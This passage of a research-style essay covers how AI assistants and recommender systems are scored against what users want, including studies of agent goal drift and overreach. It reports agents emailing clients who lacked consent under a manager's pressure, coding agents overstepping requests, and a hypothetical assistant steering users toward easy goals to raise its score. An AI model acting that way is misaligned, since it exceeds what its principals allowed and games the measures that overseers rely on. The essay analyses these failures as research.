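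Asking Ewa a year later creates a more serious problem. By then she has friends at the warehouse, rarely thinks about nursing and says she is happy with how things went. People often come to accept what they have, so a company that relied on answers like hers would reward any steering that users eventually get used to. Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' model of changing wishes, would also endorse his conversion.

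Because each standard fails for someone, the company needs evidence about why users changed course. It could keep the original declaration as the default, let users revise it whenever they like, and have an interviewer with no stake in the score ask a random sample of them for their reasons. That would identify Ana and Dev fairly reliably. It would work less well for Ewa, who may believe that she lost interest on her own.

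The company could instead try to infer the motive behind both the words and the act. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built an agent that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and looked for the reasons behind it. In one example, a student who wants to learn a subject has a chatbot do her homework because her other commitments leave her no time. Over 35 tasks, participants found that actions based on these inferred motives met their underlying needs better and were just as useful in the short run. Such an agent might have noticed that Ben still wanted to be a nurse. But if the company scored the assistant against motives the assistant had inferred, the assistant would be setting its own standard.

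### Recommending what people ideally want

Recommender systems let researchers directly compare serving people what they are drawn to with serving them what they wish they were drawn to. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models to predict both answers, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed. Scores are on a seven-point scale.

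| Measure | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal-preference recommendations were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article, however, including people who had turned it down. On a real news site, an article does nothing for someone who scrolls past it. If a score of 1 means no benefit, the average benefit per recommendation is

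actual preference: 0.52 × (3.20 − 1) = 1.14

ideal preference: 0.40 × (3.91 − 1) = 1.16

so the lower uptake cancels nearly all of the gain. This is only a rough calculation, since it treats points on a feelings scale as amounts of benefit and ignores whatever people read instead.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) tries to address this trade-off by accounting for temptation as well as how much a film would enrich the user. Temptation matters because a worthy film doesn't enrich anyone who keeps passing it over, as the Quickflix customers sometimes did. In a simulation of 50 rounds of film choices, this approach produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks or ratings.

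Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment read one article and gave their reactions straight away. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a later test that lasted ten days but had only 15 participants. It used a browser extension built for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users wrote down what they wanted to see more or less of, and the extension asked them short questions as they scrolled. It added and removed videos to match their answers, and simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm. A comparison group could do much the same but had to take the initiative.

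Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos that people said they wanted made up 49.3 per cent of the Compass feeds and 20.3 per cent of the others. Compass users spent 58.7 per cent of their viewing time on such videos, and the other group spent 21.0 per cent. These figures measure how well the feeds matched declared preferences, not whether people were better off.

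Compass also suggests preferences for users to adopt, based on what they watch. This helps people who find it hard to put what they want into words. But training a system on how well it satisfied declared preferences would reward it for suggesting whichever ones were easiest to satisfy.

### Gaming the declaration

Suppose the job-search company scores its assistant on the share of users who get what they said they wanted. Of those who ask for nursing work, 30 per cent succeed, and of those who ask for any job at all, 85 per cent do. If a share s of users declare the easier goal, the score is

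0.85s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.55s

Raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the score from 41 to 74 per cent without making the assistant any better at finding jobs. The assistant could raise s by opening with "Shall we look for something you can start soon?", by dwelling on how few nursing posts there are, or by waiting to ask about goals until the user already has an offer. Training would reinforce any of these habits that raised the score, and every recorded declaration and result would still be true. The effect that Wood and colleagues measured would also raise the score a little, because asking about a behaviour encourages it more when the behaviour is easy.

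Economists call a related problem in target-setting the ratchet effect. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, as Soviet planners often did, a factory manager who does very well this year faces a harder target next year, and so has a reason to hold back.

The job-search company would create the same incentive if it based each user's weekly goal on the number of applications they sent the previous week. Suppose a user would send five applications this week if left alone, or eight with some encouragement. Next week the user has a 90 per cent chance of matching five but only a 40 per cent chance of matching eight. An assistant scored on goals met over several weeks could score higher by not encouraging the user. Because whoever is trying to meet a target can also influence it, they can hold back now to keep a later target low, which is the ratchet effect, or steer a declaration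 to lower the target before any work begins.

The company could have a person or a fixed form ask for the declaration before the assistant says anything. It would still have to allow revisions so that Ana could change her goal, and the assistant could influence any revision made after day 1. Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom track how much of an intent came from the user and how much from the system. If the company kept such a record, it could accept the change Ana made after her day on the ward and look more closely at one that followed the assistant's suggestion.

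The company could also compare users with people in the holdout who declared the same goal. Suppose the assistant raises the success rate from 22 to 30 per cent among would-be nurses, and from 84 to 85 per cent among people who want any job. Its score would be 8 percentage points for the hard goal and 1 point for the easy one, so steering users towards the easy goal would usually lower the score. But the assistant could still raise its score by steering its best-qualified nursing applicants towards "any job", because they would find work more often than the holdout users who chose that goal themselves.

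## How AI agents depart from a declared intent

An AI agent can depart from an intent that its user declared clearly and sincerely. Suppose a nurse asks the job-search assistant on Monday to apply for posts in Leeds, then tells it on Wednesday that she is moving to York. If it applies to a hospital in Leeds on Friday, it is acting on a wish she has withdrawn. Suppose instead that she asks it to apply to three wards, and it also sends her CV to forty agencies. Her wishes have not changed, and the agent has overreached by going beyond them. Researchers call both failures "intent drift", but their causes and remedies differ.

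### Drifting from a goal under pressure

Research on both failures builds on earlier tests of whether agents stick to a goal at all. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles argued for a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. The researchers measured drift as

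drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, drift is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Also telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions reduced drift significantly in every model.

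Strong wording helped less in another test, where agents pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to return to cutting emissions. Most drifted, and they were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens.

To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long filler message, and the agents drifted little. They drifted much more when the researchers replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random text. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their past behaviour, and that distance from the original instruction matters less. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

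Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered fully in a simulated emergency room where agents had to put patients in order.

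Menon and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions partway through, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Both had resisted pressure to abandon their original goal, so an agent that resists such pressure may also be hard to redirect. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers switched to cutting emissions.

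Drift can also start late. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour speed over an extra security check, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, and by the ninth of twelve tasks it did so in all ten runs. The two other models rarely did. Some owners might welcome an agent that won't weaken security, but anyone able to add comments to the code could use the same tendency to override the owner's instructions, and a check of the first few tasks would not reveal the tendency.

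### Acting on withdrawn wishes

People revise their requests for many good reasons, and an agent then has to work out which parts still apply. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a test of this called IntentFlux. They took tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, maths and database queries, and turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. For the nurse, it might go like this:

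- Start: nursing, Leeds, day shifts
- Replace Leeds with York: nursing, York, day shifts
- Delete day shifts: nursing, York
- Add part-time: nursing, York, part-time

The agent sees only the conversation, and the grader checks its answer against the last line. Zhang and colleagues included a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade.

In a test of eight models on 125 tasks, the models got between 57.6 and 64.0 per cent of tasks fully right when the user gave the final request in a single message. In the conversations with the most revisions, they got between 18.4 and 26.4 per cent right, and every model's score fell by at least 34 percentage points.

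Long conversations are hard for language models even when the request stays the same, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. The user gave the final request at the start, then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed, for as many turns as in the conversation with revisions. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with revisions. Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. The exception was maths, where the model scored 0.667 in both long versions.

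The control doesn't show that withdrawn requirements caused the rest of the loss. It gave the model everything in the first message, while in the other version the model also had to piece the request together from scattered messages. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often correctly left out requirements the user had deleted. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was putting a new value in the wrong place.

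*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested some of these difficulties separately. On school maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0 per cent when it received the whole problem at once and 97.0 per cent when the user made two revisions. It scored 87.5 per cent when the user switched twice from one task to a related one, and 80.5 per cent when revisions, switches and gradually revealed details were combined. A strong model can apparently handle a few corrected details, but has more trouble when the task itself changes.

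Zhang and colleagues also built a partial remedy, StateForge. After each message, a second model updates a list of the requirements that still apply. If the user withdraws a requirement, the second model also removes any conclusions that depended on it. For example, if the user switched from Leeds to York, it would remove a shortlist of Leeds hospitals as well as the word "Leeds". The agent reads the list just before it answers. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-122B from a different run than the length comparison.

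| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation with revisions | 0.367 |
| The same, with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The same, with a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Even a perfect list recovered less than half, so much of the difficulty is in using the right requirements while the old conversation is still there. Two systems that summarised or compressed the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to the score with no help. A summary can keep both Leeds and York without making clear which one applies.

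The elaborate tracking may not be necessary. In a later comparison with the same computing budget, a simple recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. Users may also help by repeating their final request. In a simulation where agents used live tools to make bookings and orders, revisions to the request cut the average score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the loss disappeared when the user restated everything at the end. However, the share of tasks completed in full was 19 per cent in all three versions.

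Agents that work for weeks must also rely on a limited memory, because they can't keep the whole conversation in view. *Supersede* (2026) found that agents could read an update but failed to keep it current in memory. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap. Training a small model on updates nearly doubled its accuracy, so this may be a skill that ordinary training neglects.

### Going beyond the purpose

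Overreach can happen without any change in what the user wants. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The recipients had to be current clients who qualified as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's database met all three conditions. Emailing people without their consent could be a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

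Whenever the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that the agent had reached too few people. One message read, "Use what's in the system and do what you can". The manager never gave permission to relax a condition. In some runs the agent's standing instructions listed the three conditions, and in others they described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

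| Conditions in instructions | Manager's messages | Runs with a widened search | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Listed | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not listed | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The fair comparison is 13 runs with 4. In the abstract, Voroshilov compares 13 with 2, but the 2 comes from the version with only three messages. The difference between 13 and 4 is still large, and would arise by chance in about one in 400 such experiments if the instructions had no effect.

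In the 4 runs, the agent departed from an intent that the firm had declared. In most of the 13, the firm's main mistake was that it never declared its intent, although it had the same legal duties. The harm was also smaller when the instructions listed the conditions. The agent then emailed at most 31 people, compared with 220 in the worst run without them, 206 of whom were ineligible. Voroshilov's abstract describes all 206 (94 per cent) as people without demonstrable consent, but the detailed results show that only 131 (60 per cent) lacked consent. The other 75 failed one of the other conditions.

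The agent widened its search only after the manager complained repeatedly about numbers. It did not do so in the ten runs without pressure, the five with a single request to contact more people, or the ten where the manager complained only that the emails were dull.

Voroshilov argues that the agent drops whichever condition adds the most candidates when removed, regardless of its legal importance. The evidence is mixed. In the main database, dropping the professional-investor condition would have raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94, and dropping the consent condition would have raised it to 140. The agent dropped the investor condition and kept consent, though this gave fewer candidates. In another version of the database, where dropping the investor condition gave only 19 candidates and dropping consent still gave 140, the agent dropped consent in all fifteen runs. Both results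 would fit an agent that gives some weight to consent but abandons it when nothing else produces enough candidates.

Simple controls stopped the unlawful emails. When the search tool returned only eligible people, the agent had nobody else to contact. When the search tool was unrestricted but the instructions repeated the purpose at every turn, the agent widened its search in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email anyone ineligible. When the only control was a check before each email, it blocked 2 to 12 attempts per run, but in two runs the agent reached no clients.

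These results come from one imaginary firm and mainly from one model, deepseek-chat. In two shorter runs with GPT-4o, the agent also widened its search, and in one of them it emailed at least 28 ineligible people. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the runs alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The experiment shows that this failure can happen reliably in a plausible setting, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in real firms.

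Evidence from coding agents supports stating limits explicitly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code never overstepped the request when it stated what the agent could touch, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when it didn't. The rate also varied with the software around the model. It was between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent for one product that asks the user before continuing, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for three more permissive products.

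Developers complain about both kinds of departure. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 38 per cent involved breaking an explicit constraint and 10 per cent involved going beyond the stated task. These are shares of complaints, so they leave out any overreach the developer never noticed.

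More recent models still overreach, though usually in small ways. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions, such as why the code was slow. Three current models edited files anyway, in 6 to 31 of 100 cases. Some edits affected only comments or notes, and in a small check a human reviewer did not count those as overreach. Across all the tests, the models averaged about 1.5 on a 1-to-10 overreach scale.

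### What the final action leaves out

Suppose the asset manager trained its agent with an outcome label of 1 whenever no ineligible person received an email. Among the runs with six messages and the conditions listed, 11 of 15 would earn a 1, although the agent had widened its search in all of them. Training would discourage the final step in the other four but would do little to discourage assembling the list. The firm would also learn little from one good quarter. If the chance of an unlawful mailing is 4 in 15 each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

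1 − (11/15)⁴ = 0.71

Reviewing the emails would not help much, because each one was accurate and well written. Voroshilov points out that the problem was who received them, which a reviewer could see only by comparing the recipients with the authorised list. The same difficulty arises in coding. If an agent completes the task of tidying a folder but deletes the only copy of the passwords, it will still get full marks on a test of whether the rubbish is gone.

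An agent can overreach just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget. If reading the bank records improved the budget, a label based on the budget's quality would reward the agent for reading them.

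The firm could label searches as well as emails, but a wide search is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an unlawful email. An agent might look up clients with a blank consent field to ask the compliance officer about them. Voroshilov counted a breach only when an email went out, and left open whether the search itself broke the law. Penalising every wide search could also teach the agent to avoid useful checks, or to collect the same names through another tool. The firm could instead limit what the search tool returns and log attempts to go further, without training the agent on its searches.

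Labels can also go wrong when the user's wishes change. Suppose 100 people ask the job-search assistant for nursing work in Leeds, and 20 of them later switch to York. One version of the assistant then searches in York for those 20, while another keeps searching in Leeds. Each version finds work for 40 per cent of people in whichever city it searches.

| Version | Score against the first request | Score against the current request |
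|---|---|---|
| Follows changes | 32% | 40% |
| Ignores changes | 40% | 32% |

If the company scores an agent against the user's first request, training favours the version that ignores what users tell it later. The company may do this unintentionally, because its database stores the opening message and never updates it.

Even a label based on the current request can hide the failure. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through tasks on websites with a message that added, revised or withdrew a requirement. For comparison, they also ran agents without the message and graded them against the final request. When the message revised a requirement, most of these agents scored close to zero. They did much better when it withdrew one, probably because an answer that meets an unnecessary requirement can still be right. If the nurse drops her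 demand for part-time work but the assistant keeps searching only for part-time posts, it may still find her a job and receive a label of 1, even though it ignored every full-time vacancy.

The company could record when each change took effect and score every action against the request in force at the time. An application to Leeds would then count as correct on Monday but not on Friday. The company would also have to decide which messages count as changes. If a tracker like StateForge treated everything the manager said as a revision, it might take "do what you can" as permission to drop the consent condition, and the fix for outdated requests would then cause overreach. The nurse can change her city whenever she likes, but the asset manager might accept changes to its mailing rules only from its compliance officer.

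## Whether engagement signals track what people say they want

People usually give an AI agent an instruction, but they typically open X, TikTok or YouTube without asking for anything, so the platform has to guess what to show them from their past behavior. It records whether they clicked, replied or kept watching, and uses these engagement signals as outcome labels to train the models behind its feed.

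### From predicted reactions to a ranking

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so outsiders know more about its "For You" feed than about most others. The software collects candidate posts, and a model estimates the probability that this particular user will react to each one in various ways. In April 2023 the model predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They included reposting, replying, watching a video in the post and lingering on the post for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

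score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Posts with high scores go near the top. The weights can matter as much as the predictions. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Here are two invented posts, scored with a weight of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply:

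| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.2% | 0.25 |
| A stranger's political insult | 4% | 1% | 0.31 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

X's ranking algorithm gives some predicted actions negative weights. In early December 2026, a predicted like added 0.708 to a post's score and a predicted tap on "not interested" subtracted 55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The second figure had been 43.2 in August, so any description of these weights goes out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 version because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they didn't want.

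So far this only predicts behaviour. To treat it as a measure of what people want, a platform needs two assumptions. *Recommendation and Temptation* states them as follows: each user has a single scale of benefit that covers every option, and users always choose the option that is highest on it. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and those people give when asked "stated preferences". If both assumptions hold, revealed and stated preferences should agree, and a feed that maximises engagement serves its users well. But someone who wants to become a nurse may click on a warehouse vacancy just to see what it pays, and a reply may thank the sender or accuse them of lying.

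### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when the assumptions fail. In its model, the platform's only goal is its users' happiness, but it can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Users view posts one at a time, and each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. When it does, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after food that is hard to stop eating.

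The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough. After each post, there is a probability q that it is still interested. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session then has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, the user gains v − W per post. In the second, the reflective self is finished but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

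average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative. The results below are for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

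As moreishness (p) rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions grow from 5 posts to 9 while the user's benefit falls from 5 to 1. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and offered posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 0.89), sessions would also have reached 9 posts, but the benefit would have risen to 9. The platform can't tell from session length which change it has made. If it keeps increasing moreishness, engagement climbs until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

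More engagement can be a good sign, because more tempting posts may also be better. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit then grows until p is about 0.55, where a session lasts about 6 posts and is worth 6.5 to the user. As p rises further, sessions lengthen to about 14.5 posts while the benefit falls back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the benefit only in the first half of this range.

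The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, a philosophical choice that no data can settle. Real platforms also observe much more than session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues think even a little additional data could help platforms tell the two situations apart. The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge even when the platform is not greedy, but finding out how far they diverge on a real platform requires measurement.

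### How far ahead a user must look

A user who understands all this could refuse tempting items so that the platform might stop offering them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when that is worthwhile. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The user's reflective self decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The platform prefers to recommend the singer because those songs keep people listening longer. By refusing them, the user shows the platform what kind of user they are, but misses music they would have somewhat enjoyed.

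Suppose other users' behaviour favours the singer so strongly that an occasional refusal changes nothing. Consistent refusal then pays only for a user who looks ahead by more than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

recommendations, where r is the reward from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, the figure is 20. Users with shorter horizons do best, by their own lights, to accept whatever the platform offers. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, though the user also loses less by giving in.

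A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier, because the user can signal dislike without giving up as much music. In the first example, suppose pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort and the singer holds people's attention for twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then drops from 5 recommendations to 3.5. X's "not interested" option is roughly this kind of signal.

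Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each item and that the platform has learned how they behave, so these figures don't estimate how hard steering is in practice. Milli and colleagues cite research in which people often struggled to make their recommendations match their stated preferences, even when the platform gave them controls.

### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

Milli and colleagues measured the gap directly in February 2023. They had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed before the person could see them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed each participant both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

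People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may be what someone who follows angry accounts asked for. Comparing the ranked set with the chronological one shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small, and the study doesn't show that people dislike what engagement ranking gives them. But Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on Twitter. If time spent were a good measure of preference, one would expect people to clearly prefer the ranked tweets, including the political ones.

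The ranking changed the tone of the feed much more than it changed how much readers wanted to see the tweets. Readers judged the writers of ranked tweets to be angrier than the writers of chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets, but also somewhat happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), which may help explain why they did not reject them overall.

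Participants judged each tweet in a survey, which is not how people normally read a feed. They were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in a national survey). The higher share of Democrats may exaggerate the gap between engagement and what people say they want, given what Epstein and colleagues later found about the two parties.

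### Comparing X's feed with its users' values

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values rather than about individual posts. They used a psychological scale of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and the sample matched the country on ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from the For You feed, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made the ranking more likely to promote a post from a followed account.

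They compared the order in which each person placed the values with the order in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For posts by followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For what the ranking promoted, it was −0.15, so among posts by followed accounts, the ranking tended to select those that matched people's values less well. The ranking gave the largest boosts to the low-level values of rule-following, security and tradition, and made posts that expressed caring or dependability less prominent.

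The mismatch was much larger for Democrats. The table shows the average correlation of users' own values with the values the feed promoted, and then with the values in the posts they liked, reposted or replied to.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Reposted by users | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by users | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by users | −0.07 | 0.06 |

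A second, preregistered study gave similar results, with −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. It is therefore doubtful whether X's feed was misaligned with Republicans' values at all.

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would carry about two thirds of the total weight. A platform could then treat an argumentative reply as a request for more such posts. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is the weight given to this one rare kind of engagement. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* summarises the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but this goes too far because the likes and reposts in the table show the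 opposite pattern.

They say this explanation fits their data but still needs a causal test. The data on individual reactions are also thin. The study has 961 reactions from 149 people, and 6.8 per cent of those would be about 65 replies. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the explanation some support in a statement quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them, and that X had changed it in July 2026. Bier gave no data, but he had little reason to invent a flaw in the product.

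The partisan difference is harder to explain. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more likely to reply to posts they disagree with. In the study, the posts with the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of an unwanted feed than the answers Milli and colleagues collected. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read a post about a new security law, even though it could count as misaligned. The mismatch shows that engagement ranking selects for something other than users' declared values, but not that users would rather not have seen the posts.

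### Wanting good news sources and clicking on bad ones

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) showed every participant the same posts, which neither audit could do because Twitter and X rank whatever people post. American social media users aged 18 to 24 spent one minute on a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, some from reliable sources and some from unreliable, conspiratorial or strongly partisan ones. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed.

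Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post on a real platform and then being shown many more that they didn't want.

Kim and colleagues chose the final 20 participants because they had shown a gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Only 4 of the 38 otherwise eligible people showed no gap, but the test for having one was easy to meet. Participants met it if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that kind of content one coin or less, when an equal division would have given each post 1.25 coins. The instructions also told people to respond instinctively while a timer ran, which favours impulsive choices. The study does provide a clear case of the same people responding differently to the same kinds of content when scrolling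 than when deliberating.

In interviews, the 20 participants then arranged up to 15 new posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. The engagement ranking counted each post's reactions from everyone on Facebook, whereas a real feed would have predicted one user's reactions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested conditions closer to real use, in experiments with 141 and 250 people, and also found that feeds ranked by users' stated values differed substantially from their engagement-driven feeds.

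### Whether to believe what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because people may tell a researcher what sounds respectable and then do something else. A participant who gives three coins to a fact-checking site and none to a conspiracy page may just be giving the respectable answer. Kim and colleagues designed the interview task partly to avoid this, since people have less reason to flatter themselves when they choose for someone else. But participants in that task judge what another person ought to see, not what they want themselves, which may make their answers even more high-minded.

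The Twitter results are harder to explain as self-flattery. Milli and colleagues built each participant a new feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected both kinds of attack. People's reactions afterward also provide some evidence, since readers in a study by Khambatta and colleagues felt better off after reading articles chosen to match their ideal preferences.

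Statements can also err in the opposite direction, by resembling impulsive choices too closely. *Recommendation and Temptation* models both a choice and a rating as a mixture of how much an item enriches someone and how tempting it is, with more weight on enrichment in the rating. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a reality show scores 3 and 9. If enrichment has a weight of 0.4 when people choose and 0.7 when they rate, the scores are

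choice: documentary 4.4, reality show 6.6

rating: documentary 6.2, reality show 4.8

People watch the reality show but rate the documentary higher. The ratings differ by only 1.4, although the difference in enrichment is 5. If the model is right, ratings understate the gap between what people choose and what is good for them. The extra weight on enrichment in ratings is an assumption, based on the idea that people think harder when they rate something than when they pick it.

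The same Twitter experiment also supports the objection that people who get what they ask for will mostly hear from those who agree with them. The feed based on participants' answers was less partisan than the engagement-ranked one mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Participants in the news study, however, built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. That evidence is weaker because the study had only 20 participants, they were choosing for an invented reader, and the researchers had deliberately included both sides' views in the 15 posts. An earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, but it defined groups by race or religion. People's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than their preference for their own race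 or religion.

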